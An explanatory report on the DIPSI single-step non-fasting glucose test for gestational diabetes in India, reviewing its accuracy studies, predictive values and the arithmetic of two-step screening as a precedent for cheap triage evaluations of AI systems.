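# The DIPSI glucose test as a precedent for cheap first-stage evaluation of AI systems

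## What is the DIPSI test, and is it a screen followed by confirmation?

The DIPSI test is a blood test for gestational diabetes, which is raised blood glucose first found during pregnancy, at levels below those of ordinary diabetes. It is named after the Diabetes in Pregnancy Study Group India, the medical body that promotes it. A pregnant woman drinks 75 g of glucose in water, whether or not she has eaten, and a health worker measures her blood glucose once, two hours later. A reading of 140 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or more counts as positive. India's health ministry recommends the test for every pregnant woman, largely because the standard alternative requires an overnight fast and is hard to deliver in rural clinics.

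The counterpart in AI would be a triage evaluation, a cheap first test that determines whether a system gets a full evaluation. Full evaluations are expensive and include red-teaming (experts trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), long tasks in which the system acts as an agent, and trials with human participants. Evaluators would send the flagged systems on to the full evaluation and spend little more on the rest, so a positive result on the cheap test would only be a reason to investigate further. A positive DIPSI result, by contrast, is itself the diagnosis and is enough to start treatment.

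### Gestational diabetes and the fasting test

Pregnancy makes the body less responsive to insulin, the hormone that clears glucose from the blood. Most women compensate by producing more insulin. Thanawala, Divakar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Negotiating Gestational Diabetes Mellitus in India* that women with gestational diabetes don't produce enough to compensate. Glucose then rises, usually mildly and late in pregnancy, and usually returns to normal after the birth.

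Clinics test for gestational diabetes because treatment can reduce the harm it does. The complications of diabetes in pregnancy include pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure), stillbirth, very large babies and birth injuries. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) estimates that diabetes affects about one in six live births, or 21 million a year, including births to women who were diabetic before they conceived. It also cites evidence that up to 70% of women who have had gestational diabetes develop type 2 diabetes within 28 years. For India, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *National Guidelines for Diagnosis & Management of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* (2014) put the rate at 10% to 14.3% of pregnancies. A field study in the state of Tamil Nadu found rates of 17.8% in cities and 9.9% in rural areas.

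The full test is the fasting glucose tolerance test. For *World Health Organization Versus Diabetes in Pregnancy Study Group India Approaches* (2022), Jabeen, Amberina and colleagues gave it to women in rural Telangana, in southern India, three days after their DIPSI test. Each woman fasted overnight for 12 hours and returned to the hospital, where staff drew blood from a vein. She then drank the glucose and stayed there, without exercising, while staff drew blood again one and two hours later.

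These requirements are hard for village clinics and their patients to meet. *Screening and diagnosis of gestational diabetes mellitus* (Bhavadharini, Uma and colleagues, 2016) reports that many rural clinics lack a standardised laboratory, staff trained to draw venous blood, or the means to store and move samples. Women travel long distances to antenatal appointments and arrive having eaten unless someone has told them to fast. Fasting can worsen nausea in early pregnancy, and Thanawala and colleagues also report a widespread belief in India that pregnant women should not go long without food.

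Indian doctors had also tried the American approach, in which a short glucose test picks out the women who need the full one. Thanawala and colleagues report that in field trials, health workers often could not trace the women who had tested positive. Some who returned gave one or two blood samples and left before the last.

### How the DIPSI test works

V. Seshiah, a diabetologist in Chennai, and his colleagues proposed a glucose test that doesn't require fasting. *Diagnosing Gestational Diabetes by a Single-Test Procedure* (Seshiah, Balaji and colleagues, 2021) argues that a woman with normal insulin production responds quickly to a glucose load and keeps her blood glucose in the normal range, whatever she ate beforehand. In a woman with gestational diabetes, this response is impaired, so her glucose is already raised after a meal and the glucose drink raises it further. If this is right,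 a recent meal should have little effect on the test's accuracy and may even make the abnormality easier to detect.

The practical argument probably mattered more. Some women who are asked to come back fasting on another day will not return, and testing them on the spot avoids this loss. Seshiah and colleagues, who advocate the test, also estimate that it costs about 66% less than the international fasting procedure, even when the clinic has to repeat it later in the pregnancy.

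The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Diagnosis & Management of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus*, a 2018 revision of the 2014 guidelines, describes the procedure. The health worker dissolves 75 g of glucose in about 300 ml of water, and the woman drinks it within five to ten minutes. If she vomits within half an hour, she repeats the test the next day or goes to another facility; if she vomits later, the test continues. Two hours after the drink, the health worker measures her blood glucose. Most clinics use a glucometer, a hand-held meter that gives the result at once. The ministry chose the meter because women would find it hard to return just to collect a result. Testing a venous sample in an accredited laboratory would be better in principle, but Thanawala and colleagues point out that a meter may be more reliable than a laboratory test on badly stored and transported blood.

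Every woman takes the test at her first antenatal visit. If the reading is below 140 mg/dL, she takes it again at 24 to 28 weeks, at least four weeks after the first test. A woman whose first visit is after 28 weeks takes it once.

### Official adoption

The study group settled on the procedure in 2006. In December 2014 the ministry adopted it for all pregnant women and let each state choose the districts to start in. Seshiah, who originated the test, is listed as a contributor to both the 2014 guidelines and the 2018 revision. Between the two editions, Madhya Pradesh tried the programme for a year in one district, Hoshangabad. Staff there tested 21,358 women, 84% of those in antenatal care, and diagnosed gestational diabetes in 11% of the urban women and 8% of the rural ones. The programme then started in 11 more states.

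The 2018 revision still appears to be in force. *Development and validation of a First Trimester Clinical Risk Score (FTRS)* (Dash, Bose and Das, August 2026) cites it as the ministry's recommendation, and the Directorate of Family Welfare, Delhi (2024), drew on the ministry's guidelines for its own protocol. Practice is less uniform than policy. In a 2017 survey of teaching staff at 47 Indian medical colleges, described by Thanawala and colleagues, about 70% of respondents used the single-step, non-fasting method.

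### One step, with no confirmation

The terms "screening" and "diagnosis" cause some confusion here. Bhavadharini and colleagues use the standard distinction, in which a screening test sorts women into higher and lower risk, and those above its threshold go on to a diagnostic test, which gives the definitive answer. Seshiah and colleagues describe their procedure as both at once. It is a screening test because clinics offer it to every pregnant woman, with or without risk factors, and a diagnostic test because a positive result is treated as a diagnosis.

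In the ministry's flowchart, a reading of 140 mg/dL or more leads directly to "Manage as GDM" (gestational diabetes mellitus). The woman starts a controlled diet and half an hour of daily exercise. Two weeks later, the clinic measures her glucose after a meal to decide whether she needs medication. At 120 mg/dL or more, the doctor adds metformin or insulin; below that, she stays on the diet and comes back for regular monitoring. This second measurement is not a confirmatory test, because a good reading does not remove the diagnosis.

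Women who test negative on the first DIPSI test are tested again at 24 to 28 weeks to catch diabetes that develops as pregnancy advances. In Hoshangabad, only 33% of the diagnoses came in the first trimester. This second test is not a confirmation, because a confirmatory test would go to the women who tested positive.

Researchers also treat the result as final. Dash and colleagues followed 730 women to see whether a checklist of risk factors could predict gestational diabetes. They diagnosed it in any woman whose DIPSI reading reached 140 mg/dL, without a fasting test to confirm it. By that rule, 271 of the women (37%) had the disease.

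### The competing criteria

The DIPSI cut-off, the reading at which a result counts as positive, comes from criteria that WHO published in 1999 and has since replaced. Both the 1999 criteria and their replacements are meant for women who have fasted.

| Criteria | Condition of the woman | Before the drink | After 1 hour | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO 1999 | Fasting | 126 (7.0), later dropped | – | 140 (7.8) |
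| IADPSG 2010, adopted by WHO in 2013 | Fasting | 92 (5.1) | 180 (10.0) | 153 (8.5) |
| DIPSI | Fasting or not | – | – | 140 (7.8) |

*Lowest glucose reading that counts as positive after a 75 g drink, in mg/dL, with millimoles per litre in parentheses. One such reading is enough for a diagnosis.*

WHO's 1999 cutoffs were those for impaired glucose tolerance in non-pregnant adults. The later ones are based on HAPO, a study that compared the glucose levels of more than 23,000 pregnant women with outcomes for them and their babies. Risk rose steadily with glucose and there was no natural threshold, so the International Association of Diabetes and Pregnancy Study Groups (IADPSG) had to choose the cutoffs. It set them where the odds of three outcomes, including a baby in the heaviest tenth, reached 1.75 times the odds at average glucose levels.

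Other bodies have set different cut-offs. In 2025 the Australian Diabetes in Pregnancy Society raised its cut-offs above the WHO values, to 5.3, 10.6 and 9.0 millimoles per litre, and Safer Care Victoria's *New gestational diabetes guideline from the Australian Diabetes in Pregnancy Society* records that laboratories across the state of Victoria switched that August. Thanawala and colleagues cite an Indian study that applied eight sets of criteria to the same glucose readings and found gestational diabetes in 9.2% to 45.3% of the women, depending on the criteria.

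The test's 75 g drink and 140 mg/dL cut-off came from WHO, but dropping the fast was the Indian group's own change. That change left the test with no fasting reading, so it can miss a woman whose glucose is high only before she eats. DIPSI's guideline nevertheless lists WHO among the bodies that have approved the procedure, and the Indian ministry calls it the single-step test "recommended by WHO". In November 2025, WHO was still preparing guidelines on screening for diabetes in pregnancy.

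### How to measure a test's accuracy

Researchers evaluate a test by giving the same people a second test, the reference standard, and treating its result as correct. For DIPSI, the reference standard is normally the fasting test. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition according to the reference standard.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
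|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Cheap test negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of true cases among everyone tested, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are false negatives, or misses. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%.

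A patient, or anyone else who must act on a result, needs the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of those flagged who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of those cleared who don't have it, here 810 of 830, or 97.6%. With base rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the negative predictive value is *c*(1 − *p*) / [*c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*].

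Negative predictive value depends on the base rate, so a high value is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 people have the condition and the test is unchanged. It flags 8 of them and misses 2, and it wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. The negative predictive value rises to 99.8%, although the test still misses one case in five. Clearing all 1,000 people without testing them would give a negative predictive value of 99%. The test's positive predictive value falls to about 7%.

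A lower cut-off flags more true cases but also more healthy people, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Whether missed cases or false alarms matter more depends on what happens after the test. If the cheap test is the only step, as with DIPSI, all 170 people flagged in the table receive treatment, including 90 who do not need it. If a full test follows, those 90 lose some time and are then cleared. The 20 people whom the cheap test misses go untreated either way, unless someone tests them again later.

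A first-stage screen therefore needs high sensitivity above all, and some false alarms are acceptable. However, a review of 19 South Asian studies, cited by Thanawala and colleagues, found that DIPSI's specificity was better than its sensitivity and recommended the test for diagnosis rather than screening.

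## How many cases does the DIPSI test miss, and why do studies disagree?

Researchers who compared the DIPSI test with a fasting test have measured its sensitivity at 11% to 100%. Its specificity varies much less and is above 94% in most studies, so the disagreement is mainly about how many cases the test misses.

### The Tamil Nadu study

The most damaging result comes from Tamil Nadu, the state where Seshiah and his colleagues developed the test. For *Comparison of screening for gestational diabetes mellitus by oral glucose tolerance tests* (2014), Mohan, Mahalakshmi and colleagues gave the DIPSI test to 1,400 women at 20 urban and rural antenatal clinics in 2013. They asked the women to return two or three days later for the full glucose tolerance test, after fasting for at least eight hours. Of the 1,400 women, 36 vomited after the first drink and left the study, 293 didn't return, and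 40 vomited at the second visit, which left 1,031 with both results. Staff drew venous blood each time and sent it in cool boxes to one accredited laboratory within an hour, so bad equipment or spoiled samples probably don't explain the result.

By the WHO 1999 criteria, 83 of the women had gestational diabetes. The DIPSI test found 23 of them.

| | Has gestational diabetes (WHO 1999) | Does not have it | Total |
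|---|---|---|---|
| DIPSI positive | 23 | 21 | 44 |
| DIPSI negative | 60 | 927 | 987 |
| Total | 83 | 948 | 1,031 |

The test's sensitivity was 27.7% and its specificity was 97.7%. Against the IADPSG criteria, it found 24 of 106 cases, or 22.6%. Lower cut-offs found more cases but gave many more false positives.

The negative predictive value looks much better. Of the 987 women whom the test cleared, 927 were free of the disease, which is 93.9%. However, only 8% of the women had the disease in the first place. A clinic that tested nobody and told every woman she was healthy would have been right 92.0% of the time. The test improved on that by two percentage points while missing 72% of the cases. Overall accuracy is no more informative. The DIPSI test classified 950 women correctly, and the clinic that tested nobody would have classified 948 correctly. (The paper prints an accuracy of 94.7%,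 but its own counts give 92.1%.)

### Other studies

DIPSI's guidelines are based on an earlier study, co-written by Seshiah, of 800 women at a single centre, also in southern India. According to Mohan and colleagues, the study found 100% sensitivity and specificity against the WHO 1999 criteria. Bhavadharini and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Tamil Nadu study, wrote in 2016 that recent studies had not been able to reproduce this result.

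Some later studies have come close, though. Saxena, Verma and Goswami (2017), in *Comparison of Diagnostic Accuracy of Non-fasting DIPSI and HbA1c with Fasting WHO*, tested 800 women and reported a sensitivity of 98.04%, or 50 of 51 cases. Khan, Bal and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the diabetes in pregnancy study group of India criteria*, tested 200 women at a hospital in western India and missed none of 26 cases. Their reference standard was the Carpenter-Coustan criteria, under which a woman drinks 100 g of glucose, has blood drawn four times, and needs two raised readings for a diagnosis. These criteria probably select women with more pronounced disease, who are easier to detect. It is also odd that none of the 169 women who tested negative early in pregnancy had developed the disease by 24 to 28 weeks, since it usually appears late.

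Three studies fall in the middle of the range. *Evaluation of 75 g glucose load in non-fasting state* (Tripathi, Verma and colleagues, 2017) tested 936 women at a hospital in New Delhi. *Diagnostic accuracy of DIPSI criteria for diagnosing gestational diabetes mellitus in Puducherry* (Pravinraj, Tajudeen and colleagues, 2024) recruited 384 women at five health centres. *Non-fasting OGTT versus Fasting OGTT for screening of Hyperglycaemia in Pregnancy (HIP)* (Masood, Lakho and colleagues, 2021) took place in Karachi, Pakistan, and had only nine cases.

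Two studies report much lower sensitivity. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Evaluation of Diabetes in Pregnancy Study Group of India and International*, tested 160 women in Lucknow, and the DIPSI test detected 13 of 35 cases. In the study by Shanmugam, Gopalraj and colleagues (2025), *A Study on Diagnostic Accuracy of Dipsi Method*, it detected one of nine. Because the second study had so few cases, its 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 0.3% to 48%.

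| Study | Women | Reference standard | Cases found | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding study | 800 | WHO 1999 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Khan and colleagues | 200 | Carpenter-Coustan | 26 of 26 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Saxena and colleagues | 800 | WHO 1999 | 50 of 51 | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Pravinraj and colleagues | 384 | WHO 2013 (IADPSG) | 43 of 54 | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| Masood and colleagues | 204 | WHO 1999 | 7 of 9 | 77.8% | 87.2% |
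| Tripathi and colleagues | 936 | IADPSG | 46 of 64 | 71.9% | 96.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | 936 | WHO 1999 | 41 of 63 | 65.1% | 96.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | 160 | IADPSG | 13 of 35 | 37.1% | 80.0% |
| Mohan and colleagues | 1,031 | WHO 1999 | 23 of 83 | 27.7% | 97.7% |
| Mohan and colleagues | 1,031 | IADPSG | 24 of 106 | 22.6% | 97.8% |
| Shanmugam and colleagues | 100 | WHO 1999 | 1 of 9 | 11.1% | 94.5% |

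Thanawala and colleagues describe another comparison, in which the DIPSI test missed gestational diabetes in 34 of the 152 women tested. That is 22.4% of all the women, so the share of cases missed must have been higher. Tripathi and colleagues appear to quote 22.4% as the share of cases missed.

Two meta-analyses have pooled studies of this kind. Rawat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analysis comparing diabetes in pregnancy study group India (DIPSI)*, combined eight studies that used the IADPSG criteria and estimated sensitivity at 44% (95% confidence interval 29% to 60%). *Diabetes in Pregnancy Study Group India (DIPSI) and WHO (1999) diagnostic criteria* (2022) combined six studies that used the older WHO (1999) criteria and estimated sensitivity at 79% (interval 53% to 92%). Pooled specificity was 97% in both.

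Mohan and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues each applied both sets of criteria to the same women, and in each study the choice of reference standard changed sensitivity by only five to seven points. In Delhi, the test did slightly better against the IADPSG criteria. The gap between 44% and 79% suggests that the reference standard explains much more of the disagreement, but those two figures come from different sets of studies.

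Geography doesn't explain the disagreement either. The founding study and the Tamil Nadu study drew on similar populations, and the studies that reported 98% and 65% against WHO 1999 both took place in New Delhi. Masood and colleagues suggest that the highest figures came from studies that selected women at high risk and tested them late in pregnancy. This may be true of some, but Khan and colleagues excluded women with previous gestational diabetes and first tested the rest by 20 weeks.

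### What a single reading leaves out

The DIPSI test uses only the last of the three readings that the IADPSG criteria use. Corrado, Di Benedetto and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing Gestational Diabetes with a Probably Too Simplified Diagnostic Procedure*, measured the effect of this difference alone. They applied both rules to the same test in the records of 1,015 women in Messina, Italy, all of whom had fasted, so neither a meal nor a second visit could affect the comparison.

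The IADPSG criteria identified 113 cases. The two-hour reading alone, at DIPSI's cut-off of 140 mg/dL, found 56 of them and missed 54. These counts leave three cases unaccounted for, and the paper's four subgroups add up to 998 women. Even so, a clinic that takes only the two-hour reading misses about half the cases. The missed women were mostly not borderline on that reading, which averaged 120 mg/dL. Their readings before the drink and one hour after it averaged 90 and 169 mg/dL. The two-hour reading also flagged 49 women who were normal by the IADPSG criteria, because those criteria set a higher two-hour cut-off of 153 mg/dL.

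The Tamil Nadu data allow a similar calculation for Indian women. Mohan and colleagues defined the WHO 1999 criteria as a single two-hour reading of 140 mg/dL or more after a fast. This test detected 52 of the 106 IADPSG cases, and the same test done on a different day without a fast detected 24. Taking one reading instead of three therefore missed 54 cases, and dropping the fast and changing the day missed another 28.

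So the missing readings explain much of the disagreement with the IADPSG criteria, but they can't explain the 60 cases that the DIPSI test missed when compared with the WHO 1999 test, because both tests used the same drink, two-hour reading and cut-off.

This point also affects the 79.6% from Puducherry. Pravinraj and colleagues describe taking blood before the drink and after it but mention no one-hour sample. Fasting readings were low and closely bunched, with an average of 85 mg/dL, so few women could have been diagnosed on those alone. The reference standard was therefore probably close to a two-hour reading, which would favour DIPSI. The data also show a strange age pattern, with gestational diabetes in 9 of the 18 women aged 18 to 20 and in none of the 78 aged 21 to 25. Both are reasons to put less weight on the study.

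### The effect of a recent meal

The test's advocates expect it to be just as accurate after a recent meal. Singh and colleagues argue that it is less accurate, because glucose taken on top of a meal triggers an exaggerated insulin response, which lowers the reading and causes the test to miss some cases.

Glucose readings vary from day to day, so some women will be above 140 mg/dL on one visit and below it on the other. If that were the only cause of disagreement, about as many women would test positive only when fasting as only when not fasting. In Tamil Nadu, 60 women were positive only when fasting and 21 only when not fasting. That split is too uneven to be chance, and it fits the idea that a meal lowers the reading.

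However, in two other studies that used the WHO 1999 criteria, more women were positive only on the DIPSI test than only on the fasting test. The counts were 13 and 1 in Saxena and colleagues' data, and 25 and 2 in Masood and colleagues'. Tripathi and colleagues had 32 and 22, which is close to what day-to-day variation alone would produce. A meal therefore doesn't seem to have one consistent effect. It may matter what the woman ate and how long ago, but the DIPSI test is given regardless of either, and neither the Tamil Nadu paper nor the larger Delhi one reports results by time since the last meal. In the Tamil Nadu study, every woman also took the non-fasting test first, so any other difference between the first and second visits would look like an effect of the meal.

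### How reliable is the fasting test?

All these figures treat the fasting test as correct. Corrado and colleagues caution that it isn't always accurate, partly because its results don't reproduce well. Khan and colleagues cite a reproducibility of at most 78% for the standard procedures.

None of these studies repeated the fasting test on the same women a few days later, which would have been a useful control. If a third of the women who tested positive the first time were negative the second time, no one could fairly expect DIPSI to find more than about two-thirds of them. Without this control, we can't tell how many of the 60 missed women in Tamil Nadu would also have tested negative on a second fasting test. Poor repeatability also makes the perfect scores harder to believe, since they imply that a test after a meal agreed with the first fasting test better than a second fasting test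 would have.

Researchers also have no agreed definition of a true case. An evidence summary for the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force lists the lack of a gold standard for confirming gestational diabetes as a limitation of the research. Mahmoud, Elsayed and colleagues reviewed observational studies in 2024 and found no major difference between the IADPSG criteria and others in how strongly a diagnosis was associated with bad outcomes. But the criteria often identify different women. In Tamil Nadu, 137 women tested while fasting were positive by WHO 1999 or IADPSG criteria, and only 52 of them were positive by both. The counts from Tripathi and colleagues imply that 89 women were positive by at least one and 38 by both.

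An imperfect reference standard can make a good test look bad. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 women have the disease, and that the reference standard detects 64 of them but also wrongly classifies 28 healthy women as having it. A test that made no mistakes would be positive for only 64 of the 92 women who were positive on the reference standard, so its measured sensitivity would be 70%.

This can't plausibly explain the whole Tamil Nadu result. If the DIPSI test had been right about every woman there, the fasting test would have missed 21 of 44 true cases and been wrong about 60 of the 83 women it flagged. Few people on either side of the dispute would accept that the fasting test is that inaccurate.

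Drop-out can't explain it either. The study has no fasting result for 333 of the women who completed the DIPSI test, because they didn't return or they vomited. If 8% of them had the disease, the same rate as among the other women, that would add about 27 cases. Even if the DIPSI test had found all of them, its sensitivity would have risen only to about 45%.

### The defenders' replies

Seshiah and colleagues answer the criticism about fasting glucose by pointing out that, in the randomised trials that showed a benefit from treating gestational diabetes, doctors identified the women mainly by their glucose after a drink. They argue that there is no high-quality observational evidence that treatment helps much when only the fasting reading is raised. If they are right, many of the women whom DIPSI misses against the IADPSG criteria may lose little from being missed. Critics point to HAPO,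 the large study behind those criteria, in which raised fasting glucose alone was associated with worse outcomes, as Thanawala and colleagues note. Both claims can be true, because a risk factor isn't always worth treating. But the argument doesn't apply to the 60 women missed against WHO 1999, since all of them had a raised reading after the drink.

Defenders also note that the DIPSI and IADPSG criteria diagnose similar numbers of women. Mantri, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *National and regional prevalence of gestational diabetes mellitus in India*, cite a study by Seshiah's group that found rates of 13.4% and 14.6%. Similar totals are weak evidence of accuracy, because different women can meet each set of criteria. In Lucknow, 38 women met the DIPSI criterion and 35 met the IADPSG criteria, but only 13 met both.

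A more common defence of DIPSI is its high negative predictive value. Khan and colleagues write that the test "can definitely rule out" the disease, and Masood and colleagues call it a pragmatic screening test because its negative predictive value was 98.8%. Even Tripathi and colleagues, who are critical of the test, say that a woman with a negative result is unlikely to have the disease. That is true, but she was nearly as unlikely to have it before she took the test.

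| Study | Negative predictive value | Share of all women without the disease | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masood and colleagues | 98.8% | 95.6% | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Tripathi and colleagues, WHO 1999 | 97.5% | 93.3% | 22 of 63 (35%) |
| Mohan and colleagues, WHO 1999 | 93.9% | 92.0% | 60 of 83 (72%) |
| Shanmugam and colleagues | 91.5% | 91.0% | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Singh and colleagues | 82.0% | 78.1% | 22 of 35 (63%) |

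*Negative predictive values calculated from each study's counts.*

The repeat test at 24 to 28 weeks is a better defence of DIPSI, since most of these studies tested each woman only once. If each test had a sensitivity of 27.7% and the errors were independent, two tests would find 48% of cases. The actual gain is probably smaller, because a woman whose glucose is high only when she is fasting will pass both times.

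The last reply is that the fasting test also misses cases when women don't come back for it. If the women who return are typical, the fasting test finds more cases than DIPSI whenever the share who return is higher than DIPSI's sensitivity. In Tamil Nadu, 78.5% returned, far above DIPSI's sensitivity of 27.7%. Mohan and colleagues concede that this was in a research study, although they expect women to be more willing to return after a positive screening result. If DIPSI's sensitivity is instead 79%, the pooled estimate against WHO 1999, the two tests would find about the same number of cases at that return rate.

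## How does screening followed by confirmation work, and what does it save?

The established two-step procedure for gestational diabetes starts with the 50 g glucose challenge, the most widely accepted screening test in North America. A positive result leads to a confirmatory test instead of treatment, so the procedure resembles a triage evaluation much more closely than DIPSI does.

### The 50 g glucose challenge

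A pregnant woman drinks 50 g of glucose, usually at 24 to 28 weeks and without fasting, and a health worker draws blood an hour later. If the reading is below the clinic's cut-off, usually 140 or 130 mg/dL (7.8 or 7.2 mmol/L), her testing ends there. Otherwise she comes back another day, after an overnight fast, for the full test with 75 g or 100 g of glucose. Like the DIPSI test, the 50 g test fits into an ordinary appointment.

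Screening was meant to reduce the number of full tests. According to *Trends in National Canadian Guideline Recommendations for the Screening and Diagnosis*, doctors had been choosing women for the full test by risk factors, such as a family history of diabetes or a previous large baby. Among the women the researcher O'Sullivan followed, these factors identified only 63% of those with gestational diabetes. In 1973 O'Sullivan and Mahan proposed giving every woman the 50 g glucose challenge instead, which found 79% of cases with a specificity of 87%. Only 14% of the women who screened positive had the disease, but the full test would rule it out in the others.

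Women also find the challenge easier. Benhalima, Van Crombrugge and colleagues (2018), in *A Modified Two-Step Screening Strategy for Gestational Diabetes Mellitus*, gave both tests to 1,811 women at seven Belgian centres. About 21% complained of nausea, dizziness or other problems with the challenge, compared with 43% for the full test, and 42% found fasting difficult. The two-step procedure was preferred by 46%, and the full test alone by 26%. Pillay, Donovan and colleagues (2021), in *Screening for Gestational Diabetes*, describe a trial of 23,792 women in which a quarter of those assigned to the one-step fasting test switched to the two-step procedure. The need to fast may have been one reason.

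### How accurate is the challenge?

*Screening Tests for Gestational Diabetes* (Donovan, Hartling and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that compared the challenge with a full test. Pillay and colleagues later updated that review. The table adds the Belgian study and *Gestational diabetes mellitus in Cameroon*, which tried the challenge in a low-resource setting.

| Studies | Criteria for the full test | Cut-off (mg/dL) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
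|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 review | Carpenter-Coustan | 140 | 85% | 86% |
| 2013 review | Carpenter-Coustan | 130 | 99% | 77% |
| 2021 review | Carpenter-Coustan | 140 | 82% | 82% |
| 2021 review | Carpenter-Coustan | 135 | 93% | 79% |
| 2013 review, median of three studies | WHO | 140 | 70% | 89% |
| Cameroon | WHO 1999 | 140 | 41.8% | 86.9% |
| Cameroon | WHO 1999 | 130 | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Belgium | IADPSG | 130 | 72.4% | 70.2% |

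*Belgian specificity calculated from the study's counts.*

The glucose challenge performs best when judged against the Carpenter-Coustan criteria, probably because those criteria select more pronounced cases. *Glucose challenge test for detecting gestational diabetes mellitus* (2012) found that a higher diagnostic threshold on the full test increased the challenge's sensitivity and reduced its specificity.

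Some of the pooled figures may also be too high. In routine care, a woman who passes the challenge never takes the full test, so nobody finds out if the challenge missed her. A study that gave the full test only to women with positive results would measure a sensitivity of 100%, however many cases the screen missed. Donovan and colleagues judged 18% of the studies in their review to be at high risk of this kind of bias. The 2012 review estimated sensitivity at only 74% in studies that recruited women consecutively.

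Routine records also can't show how many of the women spared a full test had the disease. Yoles and Baevsky (2025), in *Which Cutoff of the 50‐Gram Gct Has a Higher Predictive Value*, examined 95,562 challenges from 22 years at a large Israeli health organisation. About 22% of the readings were 140 mg/dL or more, and 15% of these women had at least one raised value on the full test. The challenge spared the other 78% or so a full test.

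The Belgian study avoided this problem by giving every woman the full test and hiding the result of the challenge from the women and their doctors.

Mohan and colleagues recommend the 50 g challenge, followed by a fasting test, where clinics can't get every woman to return fasting, but they didn't try it on the women in Tamil Nadu. They suggest the WHO 1999 or IADPSG criteria for the second step. The challenge has missed many more cases by those criteria than the Carpenter-Coustan figures would imply.

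### Lowering the cut-off from 140 to 130

The reason to lower the cut-off is that the full test can correct false alarms, but women whom the challenge misses never take the full test. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 women have the disease and the 2013 review's figures are right. At 140 mg/dL, the challenge sends about 176 women to the full test and misses seven or eight cases. At 130, it sends about 268 and misses fewer than one. The lower cut-off therefore needs about 13 more full tests for each extra case it finds, compared with 20 if the extra women were chosen at random.

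Donovan and colleagues consider the difference between the cut-offs too small to matter clinically unless the disease is common. They calculate that, at this base rate, a woman who passes the challenge has a 1% chance of having the disease with the higher cut-off and 0.1% with the lower one. But the same reasoning makes DIPSI's negative predictive value look impressive. The risk to each cleared woman is small with either cut-off, yet the higher one misses 15% of cases and the lower one misses 1%. A better reason for caution is that the two estimates come from different sets of studies, so the cut-off may not explain the whole difference.

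The argument for a cut-off of 130 mg/dL is stronger under the IADPSG criteria because the challenge is less sensitive to begin with. Benhalima and colleagues report that the cut-off must be 130 mg/dL or lower for the challenge to find 70% of cases. At 130, the challenge avoided 65.1% of the full tests and missed 63 of 228 cases. A cut-off between 120 and 125 mg/dL raised sensitivity to 77% or more but sent 40% to 50% of the women to the full test.

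They also tried a modified strategy in which women with any of three risk factors would skip the challenge and go directly to the full test. The factors were obesity, belonging to an ethnic minority and previous gestational diabetes, all of which were more common among the women whom the challenge missed than among healthy women with a negative challenge. The modified strategy missed 39 cases instead of 63 and still avoided 52.6% of the full tests. The researchers picked the risk factors using the same women on whom they then measured the improvement, so it would probably be smaller in other groups.

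### The arithmetic of two steps

Let *s* be the sensitivity of the cheap test, *r* the share of flagged cases who return for the full test, and *d* the share of those cases that the full test detects. Then:

Share of cases found = *s* × *r* × *d*

The last term, *d*, is the full test's sensitivity among only the cases that the cheap test has already flagged. If both tests tend to miss the same people, *d* will be higher than the full test's sensitivity among all cases. In studies that use the full test as the reference standard, *d* is 1 by definition.

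For the cost, let *a* be the price of the cheap test, *b* the price of the full test and *f* the share of people flagged:

Expected cost per person = *a* + *f* × *b*

This assumes that everyone flagged takes the full test. If some don't return, the procedure uses fewer full tests and finds fewer cases. With base rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the share flagged is *f* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*). When cases are rare, almost everyone flagged is healthy and *f* is close to 1 − *c*. Specificity then largely determines how many full tests are needed, and sensitivity determines how many cases are missed.

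The two-step procedure is cheaper than giving everyone the full test if the ratio of the cheap test's price to the full test's price (*a*/*b*) is less than the share of full tests avoided (1 − *f*).

Cases that the cheap test misses never reach the full test, so *s* is an upper limit on the share of cases that the whole procedure can find. A better full test can't raise that limit. Clinics can raise it only by lowering the cheap test's cut-off, repeating the cheap test or giving some people another route to the full test, as in the Belgian strategy.

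The same formulas apply to a triage evaluation of AI systems, but *r* should be close to 1 because the confirmatory test doesn't depend on a patient returning.

### Turning DIPSI into a triage test

The Tamil Nadu data show what would happen if clinics used the DIPSI reading only to choose women for the fasting test. Mohan and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity at several lower cut-offs, from which we can calculate the number of women at each stage. The last column uses Seshiah and colleagues' estimate that DIPSI costs about 66% less than the international fasting procedure, so *a*/*b* is 0.34.

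| DIPSI cut-off (mg/dL) | Women sent to the full test | Full tests avoided | Cases found | Cases missed | Cost, compared with full tests for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 44 | 96% | 23 | 60 | 38% |
| 130 | 103 | 90% | 34 | 49 | 44% |
| 120 | 192 | 81% | 44 | 39 | 53% |
| 110 | 358 | 65% | 60 | 23 | 69% |
| 100 | 567 | 45% | 71 | 12 | 89% |
| 90 | 811 | 21% | 77 | 6 | 113% |

*1,031 women, of whom 83 had gestational diabetes by the WHO 1999 criteria. Counts calculated from the published percentages, assuming that every flagged woman returns.*

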